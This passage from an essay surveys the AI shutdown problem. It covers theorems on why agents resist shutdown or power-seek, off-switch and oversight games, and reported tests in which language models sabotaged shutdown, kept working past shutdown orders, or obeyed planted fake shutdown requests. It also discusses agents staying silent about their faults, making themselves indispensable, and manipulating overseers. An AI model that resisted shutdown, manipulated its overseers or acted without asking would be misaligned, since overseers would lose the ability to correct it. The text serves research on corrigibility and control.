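This works only if the human never picks the wrong reply. If the human mistakenly says "shut down" instead of "wait" 1% of the time when B is good, an agent that hears "shut down" gives B about a 1% chance of being good. That makes staying on worth about 0.98, because there are 99 rounds in which to benefit. The agent disobeys again unless an unwanted question is nearly as bad for the human as a bad act performed once.

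The archive example works the same way. Suppose the agent's later work is worth 5 to the human. The agent proposes the deletion, and the human, who knows the files are irreplaceable, orders a shutdown. Obeying is worth 0, but continuing to work without deleting the archive is worth 5. Before it asks, the agent expects 0.6 × 15 = 9 if it will obey a shutdown order, and 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 if it will ignore one. With "wait" available, an obedient agent also gets 11.

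If the human has only two replies and can enforce a shutdown, a valuable future can stop the agent from asking. When its later work is worth C, asking is worth 6 + 0.6C, while leaving the archive alone and saying nothing is worth C, so the agent keeps quiet once C exceeds 15. Its silence does little harm when the question is about old files, but an agent could have the same reason to keep quiet about a fault in itself.

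### Counting goals

In these examples, the agent's future is worth something to the human. An agent with its own goal also has a future to lose, whether or not anyone else values it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how common this is. They took a Markov decision process without a reward function and asked which actions would be optimal for most possible reward functions.

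Here, an act is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whichever function one starts with, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour that act as favour the alternative.

For example, an agent might face a fork where one path shuts it down for good and the other leads through a hall to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it will go to whichever of the four places has the highest reward. Shuffling the rewards among those places puts the highest one on shutdown only a quarter of the time, so the agent will choose to stay on in three quarters of the shuffles.

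Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If there are several states in which an agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, an agent that maximises average reward ends up somewhere else under most reward functions. Since an agent can't leave a shutdown state, it has to avoid entering one in order to end up elsewhere. "Most" here means only "at least half", but Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to three quarters for a small example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that in Pac-Man, where a living player can reach a huge number of states, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

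The discount factor matters because the rooms lie in the future. Suppose there are n rooms and every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Staying on earns the hall's reward once and the best room's reward from then on, so the chance that it beats shutdown is

(1 − γ)/2 + γ · n/(n + 1)

When the discount factor γ is 0, this figure is 50%, however many rooms there are. With 1,000 rooms, it is 55% at γ = 0.1 and 99.4% at γ = 0.99. This helps explain why the corrigibility transformation sets γ to 0, and why Nayebi's theorem for many rounds holds only when γ is very small.

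Irreversibility matters just as much. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged across many reward functions. As with the bound on long-run value in the 2020 SafeLife paper, a patient agent's power barely changes when it makes a move it can immediately undo. It loses much power only through changes it can't quickly undo, such as shutdown.

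The same reasoning suggests that patient agents will tend to avoid other irreversible acts. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a room that contains a vase. Under most reward functions, the agent has no reason to break the vase at once. By this argument, an agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually protect the archive as well as itself. But the archive may still be lost if the designers have accidentally given the agent a goal that rewards deletion.

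### Goals that fit the training data

Designers don't choose goals at random, and training rules out most goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the result still holds after training. They considered every goal that would have produced the right behaviour throughout training. These goals can still differ in situations that training didn't cover. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

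Now the agent reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or stay on. Suppose its goal gives a one-time reward of 10 for shutdown and a reward of 3 for each visit to a certain room. After discounting, all visits to the room together are worth 6, the same as two undiscounted visits. Shutdown is worth more, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 3 and the room 20, so the agent stays on. The swapped goal fits the training data equally well, because training never reached either state.

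This swap works for any state whose discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If there are n such states, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals make the agent avoid shutdown (90% if n is 9). A state counts towards n only if the agent is patient enough. For a room where the agent can stay once it arrives, γ must be above about 0.82 if the room is 10 steps away and about 0.97 if it is 100 steps away.

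Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal, and every goal that fits the training data is equally likely;
- there are finitely many states and acts, and no reward is negative;
- the discount factor is high;
- the agent can't get from the new situation to any state that it met in training.

The last assumption means that the agent has already made an irreversible move away from everything familiar. The first has attracted the most criticism.

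### Shutdown-influencing states

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that don't depend on counting goals. They concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In the basic case, these acts affect what follows only by changing the probability that the button is pressed.

- An agent that prefers the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press. One that prefers the outcomes with a press will try to cause it.
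- An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will accept a loss now to influence a press later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid a later shutdown. Suppose an agent values staying on 5 units more than being shut down. There is a 50% chance that people will press the shutdown button in ten steps' time, and the agent can lower this to 10%. Doing so gains it 0.4 × 5 = 2 units at that step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent would give up as much as 1.8 units now to achieve this, but with γ = 0.5 it would give up only 0.002. Thornley concludes that there is a worrying trade-off between patience and accepting shutdown.

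The theorem about preventing or causing a press needs only fairly weak conditions. The agent must have consistent preferences, plan by predicting its own later choices, and not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Thornley points out that anyone who wants an agent to leave the button alone must make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Utility indifference and POST do this by removing the preference between a pressed and an unpressed button.

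### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but argues that it leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to dropping it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop when asked.

One reason an agent might accept shutdown is that the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose the agent's future is worth 5 if all goes well and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, while shutdown is worth 0. The agent prefers shutdown once it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 5%, and an urgent request from people who know more than it does could easily convince it of that. The assumption that the agent still prefers an unpressed button after the request then fails. The other reason is that the agent may care about respecting people's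 wishes and so consider resisting a request bad in itself. Such an agent does not meet Thornley's condition that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

The argument from evidence is sound, but the 100-round game shows its limits. The agent in that game learns from the shutdown order but still disobeys, because it learns only about act A. A shutdown order changes the decision only if the agent takes it as evidence about its whole future. Thorstad is concerned with existential catastrophes, where the stakes can outweigh almost any future work. An agent about to destroy one archive has much less reason to take a shutdown order as evidence about its whole future.

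Thornley argues that it is hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings and cause a catastrophe, which is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment. Thorstad compares an imperfectly aligned agent to a dog that sometimes disobeys but would not kill its owner.

Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before. Listing other things they could do with the snake, such as using it to scare children, doesn't make them less likely to leave it alone. Modern AI systems also learn general concepts like theft and apply them to new cases. This is a strong objection to using n/(n + 1) as a forecast,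 but it doesn't show that agents will learn the right general rule. The CoinRun agent, for example, did not. Thorstad agrees that including plenty of shutdown requests in training would probably make agents safer.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar case against counting goals in Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. With 1,000 such states and only three rooms elsewhere, more than 99% of shuffles would favour Dreamland. If the theorem predicted how agents behave, designers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same, the number of states doesn't predict what it will do.

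Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual goal, not on shuffled versions of it. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her isn't simply lucky that those two values weren't swapped. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

These objections undermine the percentages, but a simpler argument doesn't depend on those percentages. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no chance that human intervention would correct a mistake. Whatever the goal is, people's power to override the agent lowers its chance of success, so the agent benefits if they become less likely to use that power. It could make this happen without hurting anyone, for instance by influencing the few people in charge of the switch.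 Clark concedes that the argument shows that an incentive exists but not how large it is. The incentive reverses if the agent is truly uncertain about its goal and its overseers are reliable enough, as in the off-switch theorem.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. According to Thorstad, each model worked through a list of maths problems and was told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced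 its rate to 2%.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence of danger because it comes from one task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and because most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction came from one model.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They used a similar test with a stricter standard, on which anything but immediate compliance counted as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time with no advance warning and 84% of the time when the user had told it to allow shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was unsure whether shutdown or the maths problems took priority. When the researchers made the priority clear and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 trials. It also complied every time when they said that a newer model would replace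 it. The same instructions worked in every trial with o3 and o4-mini. (With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.)

In another version, the shutdown order arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied, even with the original instructions. This is also what one would expect if the models had resisted shutdown because it would prevent them from finishing. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one reader argued that the models were following the usual logic of instrumental goals, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed it. Another replied that the experiment gave evidence only of models avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task, not of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

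The broadest of these tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. *ShutdownMod* tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real sessions with developers). It used six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording, for 63,000 trials in total. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

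In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the signature check and planted fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read during their work. Stopping was the wrong response to these requests. The table shows the percentage of genuine requests that each model failed to obey, and how many of the 32 fake ones stopped it.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by fake requests |
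|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

These results fit the logic of the off-switch game, where a shutdown order gives the agent a reason to stop only if the order depends on what the human knows. An order that anyone could have planted is poor evidence of what the human knows, so a model that can't check the source risks either ignoring its operator or obeying an impostor. But doubt about the source doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In about a quarter of all SWE-chat failures, the model's stated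 reason was that the task came first.

The seven models do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so these rates may not apply to the newest systems. The method works with any recording of an agent, so researchers can repeat the test on newer models without designing new tasks.

### What the tests can show about optimal agents

The theorems describe what an agent would do if it pursued a fixed goal optimally. A model that shuts down halfway through a task may not be that kind of agent, so its behaviour doesn't disprove the theorems but is evidence about which premise fails. When models comply with a clear order while their task is unfinished, they seem to care about the order itself, as Thorstad suggests, so Thornley's condition about tampering probably doesn't describe them well. The evidence covers only the situations tested, and Qwen's failure rate with a signature check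 ranged from 0.9% on one set of tasks to 11.7% on another.

Resistance doesn't confirm the theorems either, since a model may be confused about its instructions or suspect a trick. A better test is to change how much the model would lose by shutting down and see whether its behaviour changes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this by moving the shutdown order to the end of the task, though that also removed the conflict between instructions. Cullen and colleagues tested models on written choices, and all four models with ordinary training were less likely to give up score to influence shutdown when they had less to gain.

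Biyani and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, while on Terminal-Bench they peaked in the middle. The theory doesn't clearly predict either pattern, because an agent near the end of a task has less work left to lose but is also closer to the reward for finishing.

Finally, much of the theory concerns what an agent does before anyone orders it to stop, but Biyani and colleagues inserted every shutdown request themselves, so the models had no chance to prevent one. They note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their test. They also tested only goals given as part of a task, and a model may resist more strongly when pursuing a harmful goal it learned in training.

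## Can the human judge lasting effects?

A human's answer helps an agent only if it reflects something the agent doesn't know. The off-switch theorem guarantees this by assuming that the human knows exactly what the act is worth. In a sequence of actions, the human would have to know the long-run value of letting the agent continue, including effects that appear years later. The agent may also know things the human doesn't, because it has read the files, run the tests or inspected the machine.

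### An agent with private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the off-switch game in which each player sees only part of the situation. Chance picks a state S from a distribution both players know, and each player receives an observation that depends on S. The agent then acts, switches itself off, or waits. If it waits, the human allows the act or stops it. Both players receive u_a(S) if the act goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. In the original game, the human's observation includes everything the agent knows.

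In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

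Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, approval is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the human approves. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The players do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only on modern code. The human answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best they can do. The agent therefore bypasses the switch half the time, even though it shares the human's payoff exactly and the human is perfectly rational.

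The archive example has the same problem. Suppose the agent has read the files and knows they are clutter, while the human knows only that 60% of such archives are. The human expects deletion to be worth −2, so they would stop it if asked. The agent gets 0 by asking and 10 by deleting, so it deletes the files without asking.

Asking the human would be safe if they knew that the agent proposes a deletion only after finding clutter, because they could then infer from the proposal that it had found some. But a human who knew this would approve every proposal, so their approval would no longer protect the archive if the agent misread the files.

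### Which information restores deference

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the agent's observation adds nothing about the state to what the human has observed, even if the human doesn't see everything. Always waiting is also optimal if the agent can first send a free message that conveys its whole observation. In the file game, an agent that reports the type of code can always wait, and the average rises to 2. If the human's observation adds nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to wait.

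Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant of the file game, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these versions, and code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks. If the human sees the whole number, they approve on version 1.1 because code B works well there. They can't tell which code the agent has, so they would also approve code A on 1.1, where it does harm, and refuse it on 1.0, where it helps, so the agent does better by running code A without asking.

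Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has one of three scripts, the human has one of four types of computer, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

| Human's computer | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Type 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Type 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Type 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the agent can't send messages, it always waits. The human approves only on type 4, for an average of 2.5. If the agent can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell script A from script B and runs script C without asking. This is worth about 3.29, while the best plan in which it always waits is worth 3.25. With three messages it can name the script, so it always waits again, and the average is 3.46. (The full version of the paper has the equivalent of +1 where this table has +1.5. With that figure, always waiting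 ties for best when there are two messages.)

More information and more messages never lower the best payoff the players can achieve, so the agent is right to ask less, judged by the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues point out that this payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. If it does, an agent that acts without asking takes away the human's chance to object.

These results cover a single round in which asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff, but the payoffs can be long-run values, as in the off-switch theorem. The condition for deference then becomes harder to meet, because an agent that works for many steps keeps observing things nobody else has seen. The agent can easily send the human a complete log, but the human also has to read and understand it.

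### Questions as warnings

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies what happens when asking the human reduces the payoff. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot discovers that a shelf bracket is about to give way, so its planned grasp is worth −840 to the operator. The operator can't see the bracket. They think there is a 30% chance of such a hazard and a 70% chance that the grasp is safe and worth +430, so they expect it to be worth 49 on average. The robot can either go ahead or ask, and asking reduces the payoff by 100.

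If the operator treats the question as routine, they approve the grasp, so the robot gains nothing by asking and probably topples the stack. If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the grasp. The robot is also unsure whether this operator minds the damage, but asking is worthwhile if it estimates the chance that they do at more than 100/840, or about 12%. An operator who ignores what the question implies will step in only if they already thought a hazard more than 34% likely.

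Over repeated rounds, this operator can learn from accidents or start treating questions as warnings one round late. Either way, at least one hazardous grasp happens first. This may be tolerable in Tong's stateless repeated setting, but not if the first grasp destroys something irreplaceable. Tong calls the version with lasting effects the main open problem.

Overman and Bayati (2025) prove in *The Oversight Game* that, in games where actions change the state, the human doesn't lose when an agent gains by acting instead of asking. The proof assumes that both players' incentives follow a shared potential function and that the human doesn't benefit separately from being asked.

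### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what the agent and the human must do between them to keep the human from ending up worse off. In their model, the agent makes a decision, the human may request shutdown, and the agent then makes a second decision that can affect whether it really shuts down. They measure the human's utility U from a neutral level of 0 and state three conditions:

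- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than shutdown, given what the human knows.
- **Caution:** shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0.

Together these imply that E[U] is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. In every other case, continuing is worth at least as much as shutdown. Averaging over everything the human might observe gives

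E[U] ≥ E[U if shut down] ≥ 0

where the second inequality is caution.

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it moves the only copy of an irreplaceable archive into its own memory, so that shutting it down would leave the human 20 worse off. Its work then leaves the human 5 worse off. A vigilant human lets it continue because losing 5 is better than losing 20, even though they would have been better off without the agent.

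The proof doesn't limit the number of steps or exclude irreversible acts. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a long interaction as a series of these problems, in which the first decision stands for everything the agent has done so far. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends their standard of benefit to many rounds, where earlier acts can make stopping worse than never having started. Caution rules out that outcome if never starting has a value of 0.

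Obedience alone isn't enough, because the agent may influence the human before any shutdown request. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent with utility indifference obeys every such request but first manipulates the human, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown. The average outcome is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

Vigilance and caution are also hard to check because both refer to what the human truly values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could calculate those values could simply build an agent to maximise them. They hope that other methods can come close enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training the agent to describe the plan's consequences in detail.

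### Harm that appears late

Vigilance depends on what the human knows, so it doesn't require perfect foresight. Suppose a human sees only the file names, and 90% of archives with such names are clutter while the other 10% are irreplaceable. Approving the deletion is still vigilant because it is worth 7 on average. But the human has to use the right odds and count losses that come later. Even if nobody will need the files for five years, the human has to count that loss on the day the agent proposes the deletion, because a shutdown request made when someone misses the files is too late.

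A human who can't judge the consequences can still be vigilant by always requesting shutdown. This is safe, but in the original archive example it gives up the value of 6 that a well-informed human's answer would provide.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* that immediate judgements can be a poor guide to later results. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, who then chose a product or bought nothing. A product that didn't meet the customer's needs scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1 depending on its price. When one chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, customer satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below 0. The chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

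The researchers then showed the raters a simulated outcome of each choice before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and true scores rose together. A language model supplied the ratings used in training, but the new method also gave better results in a study with human users.

An overseer could look at simulated consequences in the same way before approving an irreversible act. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can even come from the agent's own model of the world, as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent tells the human. But the simulation has to look far enough ahead, because one that covered only the week after the deletion would show a tidier disk and no harm.

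### Tasks that are dangerous to interrupt

Caution is difficult to satisfy when stopping halfway is harmful. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI system in charge of an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. Such a system can fail the condition without doing anything wrong, unless someone else can take over at once. Carey and Everitt suggest that shutdown should ideally mean the agent stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user.

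Under this definition, the agent may still have work to do after the shutdown order. Suppose it is halfway through moving an irreplaceable archive to a new disk. Stopping immediately would lose 20, but taking ten more minutes to finish the move would lose nothing. The human has to judge whether the agent needs those ten minutes, during which a faulty agent could do more irreversible damage.

It is safer to plan for interruption from the start. If the agent copies all the files before it erases any originals, people can stop it at any moment without losing the archive. For tasks with no safe stopping point, a person or a simple backup system should be ready to take over.

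In a long task, shutdown has to be safe whenever the human might request it. Even then, caution limits only the average outcome. A shutdown worth +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −90 in the remaining case has an expected value of 0.09, so it meets this requirement.

### Long plans and frequent questions

A human who judges a whole plan has more chances to make a mistake than one who judges a single act. Suppose they assess each step correctly 99% of the time, independently, and any mistake leads to the wrong verdict on the plan. Their error rate is then about 10% for ten steps and 43% for 56 steps. In the one-round game, the agent that was 95% sure the archive was clutter stopped asking when the human's error rate reached about 10%, and the agent that was 60% sure stopped at about 43%. If a plan has the same stakes, the more confident agent would stop asking about plans of ten steps or more.

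This calculation is pessimistic because many small mistakes wouldn't change the verdict. But a human may fail to see how several harmless-looking steps combine to cause damage. A mentor who demonstrates actions avoids this difficulty because they don't have to evaluate someone else's plan.

Asking about each step separately makes the questions easier, but the human has to answer many more of them. At one minute per question, answering for a task with a thousand steps would take nearly 17 hours. The human also needs a way to refuse one act without ending the agent's work, as in the 100-round game.

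Suppose each of these thousand acts has a 99.9% chance of being worth +1 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −100. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.1 per act. If each question reduces the total value by 0.2, an agent that can't tell the acts apart never asks. It avoids losing 200 to questions and expects to lose 100 to bad acts, so never asking is better on average. But the agent also has a 63% chance of doing serious damage at least once.

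If the agent can recognise which acts are risky, it can avoid most of this loss. Suppose only 100 acts are dangerous, all of them irreversible, and each has a 1% chance of being worth −100. Asking about one prevents an expected loss of 1, well above the 0.2 penalty for asking. The agent therefore asks about all 100, for a total penalty of 20, and prevents all the damage if the human answers correctly.

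An agent that skips the other questions may still stop whenever someone tells it to. This is often good enough when its actions are reversible, since people can undo a mistake after they notice it.

### Opportunities that lapse

Waiting loses value if the situation gets worse in the meantime. In the archive example with odds of 0.9 and 0.1, deleting at once is worth 7 and waiting for a well-informed human is worth 9. If the disk is filling up and the delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 2, the agent does better to delete the archive without asking. The same is true if the chance that the opportunity lapses before the human answers is more than about 22%.

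The limit of 2 is the expected harm that the human would prevent, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. Human error lowers it further, so an agent might defer to a human who is slightly unreliable or slightly slow, but not to one who is both. For example, if the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth 9 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 7.9, and the agent stops deferring if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.9.

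Faster answers help, and sometimes the agent can also take a reversible step while it waits. If it can free up the disk by moving the archive to slower storage, with a penalty of 0.5, the human can take as long as they need to answer correctly. This plan is worth 8.5, more than deleting the archive at once. An agent that has to accept or reject an expiring offer usually has no such step.

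## Can a wrong model be corrected in time?

Sometimes the agent is wrong and the human is right. If the agent's actions are reversible, people lose only the time it takes to notice and undo the mistake. An assistant that puts letters in the wrong folders for three days leaves someone with an afternoon of refiling. If a similar error makes it delete the archive, correcting the assistant afterwards doesn't bring the letters back. When actions are irreversible, the correction has to arrive before the agent acts, so an agent that accepts correction eventually isn't enough.

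Under the off-switch theorem, an agent has a reason to obey a shutdown order because the order is evidence about what the human wants. But the agent interprets that evidence with a model that may be wrong.

### A sign error in the reward model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) uses a series of small games to show how a programming error can remove an agent's reason to obey. The agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. The human gives advice and the agent decides. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus, so the agent believes the risky path is worth 2 or 54.

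An agent with the right formula takes the risky path only if the human recommends it. The faulty agent is just as uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky path above the safe one whatever θ is. It therefore assumes that a sensible human would always recommend the risky path, and it treats any other advice as a random slip, which it expects less than 1% of the time.

In 5% of cases the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 whatever they say, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other case has a payoff above 2, so the human can't gain on average from using the agent. Even with the best possible advice, the average payoff is −1.05.

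Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, partway along the risky path. The faulty agent compares 0 with 2 or 54 and keeps going. If the programmers hard-code the agent to stop when ordered, the human can recommend the safe path and shut down any agent that takes the risky one. Working agents then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

The problem returns if the agent can take a detour around the button that lets the human order a shutdown. The faulty agent takes the detour because it would have to obey the order, which the human might give by mistake. Utility indifference doesn't reliably prevent this. In Carey's version, an agent that shuts down receives the utility it would have expected from continuing. It therefore goes past the button and lets itself be shut down if the detour would lose it 0.01 utility, but avoids the button if the detour would gain it 0.01, perhaps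 by letting it reuse the button's parts.

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the payoffs are correct. Learning more about θ doesn't help, because the error is in the formula that turns θ into a payoff. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same failure, and that a wrong discount rate can cause a related one.

Carey also discusses a test for faulty models that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The agent follows orders for a trial period, then checks how well its model predicted them. If the predictions were poor, it defers to the human permanently. But suppose the model treats a good act and a bad act as the same act. The human always orders the good one, so the agent's predictions look perfect, and after the trial it performs the bad one every time. In Carey's example, the world returns to its starting state after each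 round, so the losses build up gradually and someone may notice. If the bad act were deleting the archive, the agent would destroy it in the first round after the trial.

### One small verified module

It would be unwise to rely on a shutdown button that works only if the whole model is correct, since people need the button most when something else has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could rigorously verify. The rest of the system would have to meet three conditions, even with serious errors in its reward function, prior or list of available acts:

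- the module can override its acts when someone orders a shutdown;
- it has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- it has a small incentive to keep the module.

This is a sensible way to reduce the number of things that have to go right. Verifying the module's code can show that the module stops the agent when it receives an order, but not that the other two conditions hold, because those concern the agent's incentives, which depend on the parts that may be faulty. In the game with the detour, the override works but the agent never reaches it. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system that meets all three conditions, but doesn't construct one.

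The module also needs someone to give the order in time. In Carey's example, the human can see the agent on the risky path before any harm occurs. If the agent's first command deletes the archive, even a perfect override can only prevent later deletions.

### Fully updated deference

An agent can stop deferring even without a programming error. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an agent that considers three goals humans might have. When it starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button, it concludes that the goal must be one of the other two.

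Suppose the agent now assigns a probability of 50% to each of these two goals. Pursuing the right one would be worth 100 and pursuing the wrong one nothing, so guessing has an expected value of 50, as does dividing its efforts between them. The humans know the right goal and could achieve 60 without the agent, so shutting down looks better than carrying on.

But the agent can also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. This is worth nearly 100 if learning is easy, so the agent resists unless learning would reduce that value by more than 40. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it gains no new information from a further objection. It is then like the agent in Benavoli and colleagues' model that is certain what people want and never defers to a fallible human. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect itself now.

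A comment under the article points out that after a shutdown, humans would probably use other AI systems, perhaps including a repaired version of the same agent, instead of working alone. If this raised their result from 60 to 95, the agent would resist only if learning would reduce its own result by less than 5. Even so, an agent that trusts its own way of learning sees little benefit in a repair.

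Making the agent believe that it can't learn any more about the goal wouldn't keep it deferring to humans. It defers only because it thinks human behaviour reflects the right goal, and if it thinks that, it can learn more by watching them. If it really can't learn more, it pursues the best compromise between the remaining goals. Yudkowsky suggests that the agent would need to believe its own reasoning will go wrong even after taking this belief into account. He compares this to a dilemma in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. Nobody has turned the idea into a working design.

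### When learning is enough

If the right goal is one of the three, the agent's resistance is good for everyone, because people get nearly 100 instead of 60. Stuart Russell replies along these lines in an exchange with Yudkowsky, published in Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Alexander illustrates the problem with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When people object, it asks for their favourite colour, hears "red", and continues with red paperclips. Russell answers that an agent can become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability.

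Russell adds that continuing to observe is an action the agent can propose. If observing might do harm, an uncertain agent has a reason to ask first. Yudkowsky replies that an agent can stop learning while it is still uncertain, because it stops once more evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expects every learning rule anyone can now write down to leave the agent far from what people value. Alexander doesn't take a side, but says the main disagreement is over whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

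Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because its prior is multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence. A true hypothesis with any positive probability will eventually become more probable than its rivals if the evidence distinguishes it from them. Sometimes the evidence can't. Clark notes that inferring both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour requires further assumptions. Someone who refuses to let the agent delete the archive may value the files, or may habitually refuse things they would benefit from. If the agent's prior favours the wrong explanation, observing more refusals won't necessarily correct it.

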